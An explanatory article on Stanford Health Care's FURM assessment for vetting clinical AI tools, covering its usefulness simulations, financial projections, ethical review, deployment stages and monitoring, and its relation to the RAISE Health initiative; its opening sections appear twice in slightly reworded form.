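# The FURM assessment: how Stanford Health Care vets AI tools before clinical use

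## What is a FURM assessment, and how is it related to RAISE Health?

A FURM assessment is a review that Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system in Palo Alto, California, conducts before using an AI tool in patient care or hospital operations. FURM stands for Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models. Reviewers examine both the tool and the work that would follow from using it: who would see its output, what they would do in response, and who would pay. The review has up to three stages, which cover whether the tool is worth having, how to install it, and how to measure its effect. Each stage produces a written report for the hospital's leaders.

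RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health) is a Stanford University initiative on AI in medicine, covering research and education as well as patient care. FURM is separate from it, but is easily mistaken for a RAISE Health product because Stanford's own material often mentions the two together.

### The problem

Medical researchers publish many predictive models, but hospitals use few of them. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, described a growing concern that researchers were "building models left and right and nothing's getting deployed". Shah partly blamed the modelers, who seldom work out whether a hospital could act on their predictions at a reasonable cost.

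A hospital can also fail by trying everything. Shah called this "pilotitis" in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) and explained it as "doing pilot after pilot that goes nowhere". *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the assessment, cites an estimate of over $200,000 to integrate a single model into a hospital's workflow.

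Commercial products enter use more easily. In the 2024 lecture *Shaping the Responsible Adoption of AI in Healthcare*, Shah counted more than 30 vendor applications using AI in production at Stanford Health Care. But hospitals that buy tools off the shelf often have no effective way to check whether they stay useful.

Before FURM, most guidance for hospitals consisted of reporting guidelines and checklists covering properties of the model itself, such as its accuracy. Callahan and colleagues complain that this left each hospital to work out which checklist applied and how to turn the results into a decision.

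### Model, action and capacity

FURM is based on the idea that a prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. The benefit therefore depends on the model's output, the rule for acting on that output (for example, "call every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%"), whether staff have the time and resources to follow the rule, and whether the action does more good than harm. A FURM assessment judges all of these together as an AI-guided workflow.

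Shah's team had already worked through a case at Stanford Hospital, where it built a model to predict which inpatients were likely to die within 12 months. Doctors could then offer those patients advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The team estimated that a conversation with a correctly flagged patient would save about $8,400, while one with a patient who did not need it would cost about $3,300. On those figures, the model could save money even if most of its flags were wrong. If one flag in three were correct, every three conversations would save about $1,800 overall.

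Suppose the model flags four patients one morning and is right about three of them. If the doctors hold all four conversations, the saving is 3 × $8,400 − $3,300, or $21,900. If they have time for only one, it is $8,400 at best. If they have no time, it is zero, even though the model is just as accurate.

In practice a conversation like this takes more than a free half hour. Shah described a workflow of, say, 21 steps, three people and seven handoffs over 48 hours, during which the patient may simply go home. When the team simulated these limits, a follow-up service for discharged patients recovered much of the loss. Reaching half of those patients was enough to obtain 75% of the benefit. Without the study, Shah told Stanford HAI, the hospital might just have expanded its inpatient capacity, at a worse return. (These were simulated savings, and Shah noted that one could run the same analysis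 on patient satisfaction or on unwanted treatment avoided.)

The general calculation, which Shah sets out in the lecture, adds up the four things that can happen to a patient:

E(u) = r₊ · TPR · u(TP) + r₊ · (1 − TPR) · u(FN) + r₋ · FPR · u(FP) + r₋ · (1 − FPR) · u(TN)

Here r₊ is the share of patients who have the condition, and r₋ is the share who do not. TPR is the fraction of the first group that the model flags, and FPR is the fraction of the second group that it flags. Each u is the value of one outcome (a true positive, false negative, false positive or true negative). As written, the formula assumes that every flag leads to action. A correctly flagged patient whom nobody reaches is no better off than one the model missed, so a staff shortage moves patients from the first term to the second. Shah therefore objects to building a model first, analyzing its utility separately, and discovering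 the staffing limits last.

The choice of action also affects fairness. A model might predict missed appointments equally well for every racial group, but a clinic could respond by double-booking the slot or by offering the patient a ride, and these would affect groups quite differently. Shah thinks researchers spend too much time on whether a model is equally accurate for everyone and too little on whether everyone benefits equally from the actions taken in response.

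### Who built it

The Data Science team at Stanford Health Care developed the assessment. The team is part of Technology and Digital Solutions, the IT organisation of Stanford Medicine, which includes the medical school and its hospitals. Alison Callahan is the first of the paper's 24 authors and Shah is the last; the others include emergency physicians, computer scientists and a law professor. The preprint came out in February 2024. *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal on health care delivery, published the article on 18 September 2024, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*.

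Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anesthesiologist and bioethics researcher, created the ethical part of the assessment. They now direct a lab for it, HEAL-AI (Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence). Sneha Jain, a cardiologist, worked on the methods for prospective evaluation, the study of a tool once it is live. In 2024, Jain and Shah founded GUIDE-AI, a Stanford lab that develops and tests ways of evaluating medical AI.

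Much of FURM predates its name. In his lecture, Shah divides the assessment into 13 parts, from a statement of need to a business case, and dates the work behind them from October 2015 to April 2023. Callahan and colleagues describe only three pieces as new: the simulation of usefulness under limited capacity, the financial projections, and the ethical review before deployment.

### RAISE Health

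Stanford Medicine and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) launched RAISE Health on 14 June 2023. Lloyd Minor, dean of the medical school, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of HAI, led the initiative. In the launch announcement, Stanford HAI (2023) gave it three goals: to improve clinical care through the responsible use of AI, to speed up research on the biggest problems in health and medicine, and to help patients, care providers and researchers navigate advances in AI. The founders promised a platform for resources, a framework of ethical standards and safeguards, and regular meetings of experts and decision makers.

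Stanford University (2024) reported that nearly 4,000 people attended a half-day RAISE Health symposium that May. The initiative also funds research, and *RAISE Health inaugural seed grant recipients announced* (Armitage, 2025) lists five projects with grants of up to $100,000 each.

The RAISE Health home page offers a summary report of the first symposium, a highlights video and a monthly newsletter, but no procedure of its own for assessing an AI tool. It still lists the ethical framework from the 2023 announcement as something the initiative is "defining". The closest thing to a standard is Armitage's definitions of the words in the name, but a hospital could hardly use them to approve or reject a product. "Safe", for instance, means that people can trust an AI system in health care settings and that it performs consistently under the conditions of its use.

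### How the two connect

In their introduction, Callahan and colleagues describe RAISE Health as the initiative that guides responsible AI across Stanford Medicine, then write that the Data Science team developed FURM "against this backdrop". They do not say that RAISE Health commissioned the assessment, paid for it or runs it. The IT organisation's page, Stanford Medicine's *Innovation*, credits FURM to Shah and describes RAISE Health in a separate paragraph.

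A more specific link between FURM and RAISE Health is the Responsible AI Lifecycle (RAIL), Stanford Health Care's institution-wide procedure, dating from 2023, for proposing, evaluating, validating and monitoring AI. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, staff use RAIL to determine when a FURM assessment is necessary, and RAIL is based on principles from RAISE Health. On that account, RAIL turns the initiative's general principles into rules about which proposals need a FURM assessment. However, the connection between RAIL and RAISE Health has thin support. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes RAIL at some length and does not trace it to RAISE Health.

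### Does every AI tool need an assessment?

Stanford's accounts differ on whether every AI tool needs a FURM assessment. Callahan and colleagues state that every AI system proposed for deployment in the health system requires one. They say the rule lets the hospital track its AI projects, prioritize them, and answer outside questions such as those the California Attorney General sent in 2023. David Magnus, a Stanford bioethicist, repeated the rule in slides for the California State Assembly (Magnus, in *AI Governance at Stanford*). Stanford Health Care's *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably* promises patients an assessment before the hospital adopts "any new AI tool".

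Shah later told Becker's Hospital Review that some tools, such as AI transcription in a Zoom meeting, do not need a FURM assessment. Shah said the point of RAIL was to make sure the team did assessments "on the right things".

RAIL's risk tiers probably explain most of the gap. Shah and colleagues write that RAIL contains guidelines for sorting proposals by risk, for the required FURM assessments, and for monitoring afterwards. If meeting transcription falls into a low tier, the hospital can have a rule that covers every proposal and still send only some of them to a full assessment. Shah and colleagues also say that the ethics assessment takes place "when applicable", which suggests that the amount of review varies. But they do not list the tiers or say which ones require a FURM assessment, so this explanation is an inference, and an outside hospital could not copy the sorting rule from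 their description.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that the hospital began with a universal rule and later relaxed it, because RAIL began in 2023 and the preprint with the universal rule came out in February 2024. Even that preprint reports an exception, a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages, for which the team assessed only ethical questions. Workload must also have limited full assessments, since the team had the staff to complete only about one assessment stage a month and the hospital already had dozens of AI applications running. I suspect "every AI system" described an intention, or else meant every system that reached the Data Science team as a serious proposal.

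## What is a FURM assessment, and how is it related to RAISE Health?

A FURM (Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models) assessment is Stanford Health Care's review of an AI tool before it is used in patient care or hospital operations. Stanford Health Care is Stanford University's hospital system in Palo Alto, California. Besides the tool itself, reviewers consider who would see its output, what they would do in response, and who would pay. The review has up to three stages, which cover whether the tool is worth having, how to install it, and how to measure its effect. Each stage ends in a written report.

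RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health) is separate from FURM. It is a joint initiative of Stanford Medicine (the university's medical school and hospitals) and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and it covers research, education and patient care. Stanford's own material often mentions FURM and RAISE Health together, so it is easy to mistake FURM for a RAISE Health product.

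### The problem

Medical researchers publish many predictive models, but hospitals use few of them. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, described a growing concern that researchers were "building models left and right and nothing's getting deployed". Shah partly blamed the modelers, who seldom work out whether a hospital could act on their predictions at a reasonable cost.

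A hospital can also fail by trying everything. Shah described this problem, nicknamed "pilotitis", in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) as "doing pilot after pilot that goes nowhere". *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the assessment, cites an estimate that integrating a single model into a workflow costs over $200,000.

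Hospitals adopt commercial products more easily. In the 2024 lecture *Shaping the Responsible Adoption of AI in Healthcare*, Shah counted more than 30 vendor applications using AI in production at Stanford Health Care. But hospitals that buy tools off the shelf often have no effective way to check whether the tools stay useful.

Before FURM, most guidance for hospitals consisted of reporting guidelines and checklists covering properties of the model itself, such as accuracy. Callahan and colleagues complain that this left each hospital to work out which checklist applied and how to use the results to make a decision.

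### Model, action and capacity

FURM is based on the idea that a prediction doesn't help a patient until somebody acts on it. The benefit therefore depends on the model's output, the rule for acting on that output (for example, "call every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%"), whether staff have the time and resources to follow the rule, and whether the action does more good than harm. A FURM assessment covers the whole AI-guided workflow, which consists of the output, the rule and the staff.

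Shah's team had already worked through a case at Stanford Hospital, where it built a model to predict which inpatients were likely to die within 12 months. Doctors could then offer those patients advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The team estimated that each conversation would save about $8,400 if the patient was correctly flagged and cost about $3,300 if the patient did not need it. On those estimates, the model would save money even if only one flag in three were correct, because the three conversations together would save a net $1,800.

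Suppose the model flags four patients one morning and is right about three of them. If the doctors hold all four conversations, the saving is 3 × $8,400 − $3,300, or $21,900. With the same model accuracy, the saving is at most $8,400 if they have time for only one conversation, and zero if they have time for none.

In practice a conversation like this takes more than a free half hour. Shah described a workflow of, say, 21 steps, three people and seven handoffs over 48 hours, during which the patient may simply go home. When the team simulated these limits, a follow-up service for discharged patients recovered much of the loss. Reaching half of those patients was enough to obtain 75% of the benefit. Without the study, Shah told Stanford HAI, the hospital might just have expanded its inpatient capacity, at a worse return. (These were simulated savings, and one could run the same analysis on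 patient satisfaction or on unwanted treatment avoided.)

The general calculation, which Shah sets out in the lecture, adds up the four things that can happen to a patient:

E(u) = r₊ · TPR · u(TP) + r₊ · (1 − TPR) · u(FN) + r₋ · FPR · u(FP) + r₋ · (1 − FPR) · u(TN)

Here r₊ is the share of patients who have the condition and r₋ the share who do not. TPR is the fraction of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and FPR is the fraction of patients without it whom the model flags. Each u is the value of one outcome (a true positive, a false negative, a false positive or a true negative). The formula assumes that every flag leads to action. A correctly flagged patient whom nobody reaches ends up no better off than one the model missed, so a staff shortage moves patients from the true-positive term to the false-negative term. Shah therefore objects to building a model first, analyzing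 its utility separately, and running into the staffing limits last.

The choice of action also affects fairness. Even if a model predicts missed appointments equally well for every racial group, a clinic could respond by double-booking the slot or by offering the patient a ride, and these would affect groups of patients quite differently. Shah thinks researchers spend too much time on whether a model is equally accurate for everyone and too little on whether everyone benefits equally from the actions it leads to.

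### Who built it

The Data Science team at Stanford Health Care developed the assessment. The team is part of Technology and Digital Solutions, Stanford Medicine's IT organisation. The paper has 24 authors, with Alison Callahan listed first and Shah last. The others include emergency physicians, computer scientists and a law professor. They released the preprint in February 2024, and *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal on health care delivery, published the article on 18 September 2024, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*.

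Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anesthesiologist and bioethics researcher, created the ethical part of the assessment. They now direct a lab for that work, the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI). Sneha Jain, a cardiologist, worked on the methods for prospective evaluation, which studies a tool once it is in use. In 2024, Jain and Shah founded GUIDE-AI, a Stanford lab that develops and tests ways of evaluating medical AI.

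Much of FURM is older than the 2024 paper. In the lecture, Shah breaks the assessment into 13 parts, from a statement of need to a business case, and dates the work behind them to between October 2015 and April 2023. Callahan and colleagues claim that only three pieces are new: the simulation of usefulness under limited capacity, the financial projections, and the ethical review before deployment.

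### RAISE Health

RAISE Health began on 14 June 2023 under Lloyd Minor, dean of the medical school, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of HAI. In the launch announcement, Stanford HAI (2023) gave the initiative three goals: to improve clinical care through the responsible use of AI, to speed up research on the biggest problems in health and medicine, and to help patients, care providers and researchers navigate advances in AI. The founders promised a platform for resources, a structured framework of ethical standards and safeguards, and regular meetings of experts and decision makers.

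Stanford University (2024) reported nearly 4,000 attendees at a half-day RAISE Health symposium that May. The initiative also funds research. Its first five seed grants were worth up to $100,000 each (Armitage, 2025).

RAISE Health offers much less guidance. Its home page has a summary report of the first symposium, a highlights video and a monthly newsletter, but no procedure of its own for assessing an AI tool. The page still describes the ethical framework from the 2023 announcement as something the initiative is "defining". The closest thing to a standard is Armitage's definitions of the words in the name, which a hospital could hardly use to approve or reject a product. "Safe", for instance, means that people can trust an AI system in health care settings and that it performs consistently across the conditions of its use.

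### How the two connect

In their introduction, Callahan and colleagues describe RAISE Health as the initiative that guides responsible AI at Stanford Medicine, then write that the Data Science team developed FURM "against this backdrop". They do not say that RAISE Health commissioned, funded or runs the assessment. The IT organisation's page, Stanford Medicine's *Innovation*, likewise presents FURM as Shah's work and covers RAISE Health in a separate paragraph.

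A more specific link between FURM and RAISE Health runs through the Responsible AI Lifecycle (RAIL), Stanford Health Care's institution-wide procedure, dating from 2023, for proposing, evaluating, validating and monitoring AI. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, staff use RAIL to determine when a FURM assessment is necessary, and RAIL rests on principles from RAISE Health. On this account, RAISE Health supplies general principles, RAIL turns them into rules about which proposals need what scrutiny, and a FURM assessment provides that scrutiny. The link between RAISE Health and RAIL has thin support. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAIL works but does not trace it to RAISE Health.

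### Does every AI tool need an assessment?

Stanford's accounts differ on which AI tools need a FURM assessment. Callahan and colleagues state that every AI system proposed for deployment in the health system requires one. They say the rule lets the hospital keep track of its AI projects, set priorities among them, and answer outside questions, such as those from the California Attorney General in 2023. The Stanford bioethicist David Magnus repeats the rule in *AI Governance at Stanford*, a set of slides for the California State Assembly. Stanford Health Care tells patients in *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably* that its governance group assesses "any new AI tool" before adoption.

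Shah later told Becker's Hospital Review that some tools, such as AI transcription in a Zoom meeting, do not need an assessment. Shah said the point of RAIL was to make sure the team did assessments "on the right things".

RAIL's risk tiers probably account for most of the gap. Shah and colleagues write that RAIL contains guidelines for sorting proposals by risk, for the FURM assessments they require, and for monitoring afterwards. If meeting transcription falls into a low tier, the hospital can have a rule that covers every proposal and still fully assess only some of them. They also write that the ethics assessment takes place "when applicable", which suggests that the amount of review varies. But they do not list the tiers or say which ones require a FURM assessment, so this is an inference, and another hospital could not copy the sorting rule from their description.

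The dates do not fit well with the idea that the hospital began with a universal rule and later relaxed it, because RAIL began in 2023 and the preprint with the universal rule came out in February 2024. Even that preprint reports an exception. For a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages, the team assessed only the ethical questions. Workload must also have encouraged exceptions, since the team had the staff to complete only about one assessment stage a month and the hospital already had more than 30 AI applications running. "Every AI system" may have described an intention, or may have meant every system that reached the Data Science team as a serious proposal.

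### Who takes part, and who decides

An assessment begins when a requestor brings a use case to the Data Science team. The requestor may be a clinician who has noticed a problem, a researcher who has built a model, or a company with a product to sell. The team also looks for problems by interviewing managers and shadowing employees, because people who know little about AI may not think to ask. An assessment coordinator on the team handles the logistics and compiles the report. Component leads are each responsible for one part of the review, and they include clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators. If the recommendation is not to go ahead, the team and the requestor discuss what changes to the model or the workflow might alter it.

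The report then goes to the Data Science Executive Committee, whose members are leaders of Stanford Health Care and the medical school. They read first-stage reports at a dedicated monthly meeting. Callahan and colleagues write that the committee "recommends" which proposals advance and which get money and technical support, whereas HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes the committee as making the decision. The difference may be mostly formal. The IT organisation uses FURM assessments when it handles project approvals and allocates its own resources, but the committee decides whether a proposal passes. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Christopher Sharp, the chief medical information officer, said that top executives sit on these committees themselves and do not delegate the work. In August 2025, the hospital's executive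 leadership also approved the organisation-wide rollout of ChatEHR, Stanford's in-house system for using language models on patient records.

The Data Science team has a stake in the outcome because it builds AI tools as well as assessing them, and it aims to deploy three to five projects a year. The ethical review gives the committee a second source of advice. HEAL-AI, the lab that does this review, conducts its own interviews, delivers its own report, and sees helping the hospital "say no" as part of its job.

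## What happens at each stage of an assessment?

Callahan and colleagues name the three stages "What and Why", "How", and "Impact". A new proposal starts at the first stage and moves on only if the report supports it. A tool that was in use before the Data Science team existed can go straight to the second or third.

Before any analysis, the team holds a "what to expect" session with the requestors, then an intake session to collect the information for Stage 1. After each stage, the team debriefs the requestors, going through the report one component at a time. At its pace of one stage a month, the team estimated that it would have two assessments in progress at once. By Little's law, the number in progress equals the rate of completion multiplied by the time each one takes, so those figures imply about two months per assessment.

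### Stage 1: the problem and the workflow

Stage 1 starts with a written description of the problem, the patients concerned, and what staff would do with the model's output. The model does not have to exist yet. The team also checks for existing alternatives to the model.

The main product is a workflow diagram that marks each point where the model's output leads to an action. The one assessment published in full concerns a tool for finding undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease (PAD), a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Patients with a high risk score get a test comparing blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, then see a specialist if necessary. The team needs numbers for each step, such as how many tests a technician can do in a day and how long a specialist visit takes. It also notes the likely value of true and false positives and negatives. For PAD, it rated false positives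 "lowest cost" and gave bleeding from aspirin as an example of the harm.

The rest of Stage 1 depends on this information. Once it is ready, the team can do the simulation, the financial projection and the ethical review in any order.

### Simulating usefulness with APLUS

APLUS is open-source software that Michael Wornow, Elsie Gyang Ross, Callahan and Shah published in 2023. According to the APLUS ML documentation, it is meant to show whether the benefits of using a model in a particular workflow outweigh the costs, "and by how much".

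The user describes the workflow as a state machine, which is a list of the situations a patient can be in and the conditions for moving from one to another. The user also supplies the capacity of the staff, the value of each possible end point, and a file of the model's predictions. The software then moves patients through the workflow as simulated time passes. For example, a patient with a high score might reach the specialist if an appointment is free and go untreated otherwise. The output includes the value achieved and a full history of the simulation, so an analyst can see where patients dropped out, then change the number of nurses and run the simulation again.

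The unit of value depends on the project. For a tool meant to reduce readmissions, the team might count the days a patient spends in hospital during the six months after discharge. For one that screens emergency patients for a heart attack, the team would use the time they wait to be seen. In the PAD simulation, the team used remaining years of life, adjusted for quality.

To compare workflows, the team expressed the PAD results on a scale from 0% to 100%:

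relative utility = (U(model with limits) − U(treat no one)) / (U(model without limits) − U(treat no one))

Here U is the average value achieved per patient. A result of 40% would mean that full appointment books, unread alerts and other limits had kept the hospital from achieving 60% of the possible gain. The percentage does not show how large the possible gain was, so a workflow could achieve 90% of it and still produce too little benefit to be worthwhile.

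The answer also depends on how the team expects staff to behave. In the PAD simulation, the team assumed that doctors would ignore some alerts but that nurses reviewing a list would not. The team acknowledged that nurses might tire of alerts too.

### Net benefit under a capacity limit

Net benefit is a simpler calculation, which credits a model for its true positives and subtracts a penalty for its false positives. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the standard formula:

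net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The threshold, pₜ, is the predicted risk at which a clinician would act. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* includes an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Each false positive is weighted by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so four false positives cancel out one true positive.

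One can derive the formula from the expected-utility sum in the previous section. Subtracting the value of treating no one leaves:

(TP/n) × [u(TP) − u(FN)] − (FP/n) × [u(TN) − u(FP)]

The first bracket is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and the second is what a patient without it loses. At the threshold, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so the second bracket divided by the first is pₜ/(1 − pₜ). Dividing the expression by the first bracket therefore gives net benefit.

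Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the cancer, and that a model flags 200 patients, 80 of them correctly. The net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.25, or 0.05, which is as good as finding 50 cancers with no false alarms. (A perfect model would score 0.1.) Now suppose the clinic can see only 100 of the 200. If it picks them at random, it will see 40 true positives and 60 false ones on average, and the net benefit falls to 0.025. If it starts with the highest scores and 50 of those patients have the cancer, the net benefit is 0.0375, which recovers half of the loss without hiring anyone.

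Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit achievable under such a limit the realized net benefit. They call a constraint absolute if, for example, a hospital has three free intensive care beds and cannot add more, and relative if it can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. In their case studies of a hypothetical intensive care model, converting beds recovered some of the lost benefit, but with a higher penalty for false positives. Accounting for the limit also changed the best way to allocate the beds.

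A hospital can calculate realized net benefit or run an APLUS simulation before the model affects anybody's care. The simulation is more useful when there are several bottlenecks in a row, because adding nurses does nothing if the specialist they refer patients to is already fully booked.

### Projecting the finances

The financial projection compares the proposed workflow with current practice. Analysts estimate how many patients the workflow would affect and what would happen to them. They add up the costs of building or buying the system, maintaining it, paying the staff who act on its output, and providing any care that follows. The forecast covers the deployment year and the next five years. The analysts also test how much it changes if one assumption, such as inflation or the share of patients flagged, rises by 10%.

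In their summary of the first six assessments, Callahan and colleagues label each project either "independently sustainable" or in need of external support. A project that needs support can still go ahead. The aim is to identify extra costs early enough for the hospital to budget for them. The hospital's finance staff help find and analyze the data. Each projection is custom work, and there is no equivalent of APLUS for it.

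### The ethical review

The ethical review is mainly a search for value mismatches, which are conflicts between what different groups, such as developers, clinicians and patients, want from a tool. Callahan and colleagues organize the interviews around seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and autonomy. The first five correspond to the principles the US Defense Innovation Board proposed for military AI in 2019, which the paper cites. The other two are standard principles of medical ethics.

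Interviewers ask who will be accountable for the model's performance once it is in use (responsibility) and whether staff have a way to switch it off (governance). Questions about autonomy include what, if anything, patients should be told. Questions about nonmaleficence cover whether the expected benefits rest on realistic assumptions about how clinicians will respond, which also helps check the simulation. The reviewers then propose changes to the model or workflow, or ask the developers to propose them.

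The early reviews could be limited. For the PAD tool, the ethics reviewers interviewed only the people leading its design. They acknowledged that they had not captured other stakeholders' views and had assessed no value mismatches except unintended uses of the prediction.

HEAL-AI now has a fuller procedure, which it aims to complete within 30 days. After an intake interview about how the tool works, its staff interview eight to ten people from three groups:

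- proposers, meaning the developers and the clinicians planning the rollout
- users, or prospective users if there is no pilot yet
- current or former Stanford Health Care patients who have volunteered

The interviews cover benefits, risks and burdens, along with subjects such as privacy, consent, cost and bias. HEAL-AI also holds focus groups with its Patient Partner Panel, a standing group of patients it trains in the basics of AI. Staff analyze the transcripts for recurring themes and draft a report. The patient panel reviews the draft, and a panel of AI ethics experts checks that it is complete and that its recommendations are strong enough. The proposers get feedback throughout, an approach HEAL-AI calls a "coaching model".

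Eight to ten interviews across three groups is about three people per group. That may be enough to discover an objection nobody had thought of, but not to estimate how many patients share it. The focus groups help, although patients who volunteered and received training in AI may not think like other patients.

The patient panel considers, among other things, how to divide the risk of error between false positives and false negatives. The threshold in the net benefit formula represents the same judgment. In the PAD simulation, however, the values came from clinicians and an earlier cost-effectiveness study. HEAL-AI does not mention passing patients' answers to the people who run APLUS, though doing so would be an obvious improvement.

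A $1 million award from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a US research funder, supports the development of this process. According to Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*, Char and Mello lead the project and plan to write a playbook for other health care organizations. They are also developing FairFlow, a tool that simulates how different groups of patients would fare under a workflow. For instance, some patients may find it harder than others to come in for a follow-up visit that a model recommends.

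### Stage 2: preparing to deploy

Stage 2 covers the technical and organizational work of installing the tool. It has four components, and the amount of work in the first two depends on whether a model already exists.

**Model formulation.** If no model exists yet, the team recommends what a new one should predict. For PAD, this was the probability that a patient would develop the disease within a year.

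**Training and testing.** The team recommends a learning method and a way to test the model on the hospital's historical data. The PAD plan called for training on 80% of the data and testing on the other 20%. For patients with the disease, the team excluded everything recorded in the 60 days before diagnosis. Otherwise the model might have learned to recognize the tests and billing codes that accompany a diagnosis, which would not help it find undiagnosed patients.

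Callahan and colleagues write that the testing protocol should measure clinical utility as well as accuracy. The PAD plan lists only one metric, AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUROC doesn't reflect staff capacity, so in this case the Stage 1 simulation provided the check on usefulness.

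**Deployment on local systems.** The team records where the data comes from, how often it is updated, and whether the model will run on the hospital's own computers, in the cloud or through a vendor. In the PAD design, a cloud system retrieves data from the electronic health record, runs the model on a batch of patients, and sends the predictions back to the record. It also saves a copy of the data and predictions for monitoring. An existing model may need rewriting before it can run reliably in the hospital, which adds to the cost.

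**Organizational integration.** The team identifies a clinical representative to champion the workflow, a budget owner to make the financial decisions, and an application owner to manage the computing. It also plans the training and rollout. Ideally, the clinical representative and the budget owner are involved in Stage 1, because a forecast of staffing costs is of little use unless someone has agreed to pay them.

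A project can end at Stage 2 if the hospital lacks the necessary infrastructure. The stages can overlap. The Stage 1 report on PAD included results from a month of running the model silently, which is officially part of Stage 3.

### Stage 3: testing the tool in use

In a silent deployment, the model runs on live data but staff do not see its output. A sepsis model, for example, would score every patient admitted to intensive care without raising any alerts. The team checks that the system processes data correctly and that its inputs and outputs stay stable and resemble those in the historical tests. This can expose a faulty data feed or an unexpectedly large number of flags. Because nobody acts on the predictions, the team cannot tell at this stage whether patients benefit.

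The team then turns on the whole workflow, which Callahan and colleagues call a "loud" deployment, and measures its effects on patients, operations and staff behavior. If a rigorous test is needed, Callahan and colleagues suggest randomizing who receives the intervention. The PAD plan was to rank eligible patients by risk and assign them alternately to an outreach list or a control group. This is alternation rather than randomization, because staff who know the pattern can predict the next assignment. If the results looked good after three months, the team could switch to a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually receives the intervention, in random order.

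The main outcome of the 12-month study was the number of PAD diagnoses. That is a fairly easy test to pass, since inviting more people for testing usually produces more diagnoses. Secondary outcomes included treatment, quality of life and deaths, but the plan left amputations and heart attacks for possible longer-term study. The team had not yet decided how many patients it needed.

### Monitoring, updating and retiring

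The other part of Stage 3 is a monitoring plan. For PAD, the main difficulty was delay. The model predicts a diagnosis within a year, so the team must wait a full year to know that a flagged patient did not receive one. By then, a faulty model could have been sending patients for unnecessary tests for months. The team therefore chose measures that it could check sooner:

| Measure | When the team checks it | What triggers a review | Who tracks it |
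|---|---|---|---|
| Input data, such as patient demographics and numbers of lab orders | Monthly | Shift of more than 1 standard deviation from the historical test data | Machine learning operations team |
| Risk scores and flags, by age, race, sex and ethnicity | Monthly | Change of more than 1 standard deviation in the mean | Machine learning operations team |
| Sensitivity at three months (the share of patients diagnosed by then whom the model had flagged) | As diagnoses arrive | Change of more than 1 standard deviation | Machine learning operations team |
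| Share of patients in the outreach group who receive a call or message and a test order | Monthly | Change of more than 1 standard deviation | Data Science team and physician champion |
| Share of contacted patients who complete the test | Monthly | Change of more than 1 standard deviation | Data Science team and physician champion |
| Share of patients with a positive test who receive medication or surgery | Monthly | No numerical trigger | Data Science team and physician champion |

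The triggers are ambiguous because Callahan and colleagues do not specify which standard deviation they mean. If they mean the variation between individual patients, the average would have to move a very long way to trigger an alarm. If they mean the normal variation between monthly averages, roughly one month in three would trigger an alarm even when nothing was wrong.

Once the workflow is live, the model also appears more sensitive than it is. Staff send flagged patients for testing, so those patients are more likely to be diagnosed than equally sick patients the model missed. The control group should give a fairer estimate of sensitivity.

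The team reviews the need for an update every quarter in the first year, then annually if the process is stable. When a measure crosses its trigger, the operations team first looks for changes in the data feeding the model. If it finds none, the data scientists talk to the clinicians using the tool. They may learn that the clinic is seeing sicker patients and the model is working properly, in which case they leave the model alone. Otherwise they can update it or recommend retiring it. The data scientists, the physician champion and the budget owner decide together whether to retire it. If they do, the hospital archives the model and stops sending out its patient lists.

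Stanford has since developed this into a general monitoring framework that it uses for both traditional and generative AI. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means that the software is running without errors and that changes to other hospital systems have not disrupted it. Performance means that its output remains accurate as changes in medical practice alter the input data. Impact means that it still benefits clinicians and patients.

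The monitoring plan specifies when to review each measure, who must respond if it changes, and what they should do. The PAD plan already had much of this structure, but the operations team would inspect the data feed only after another measure had changed. Under the newer framework, the hospital checks for technical faults directly. For example, if a laboratory renamed a test and the model stopped receiving the results, staff could catch the problem before it altered the predictions enough to trigger a review.

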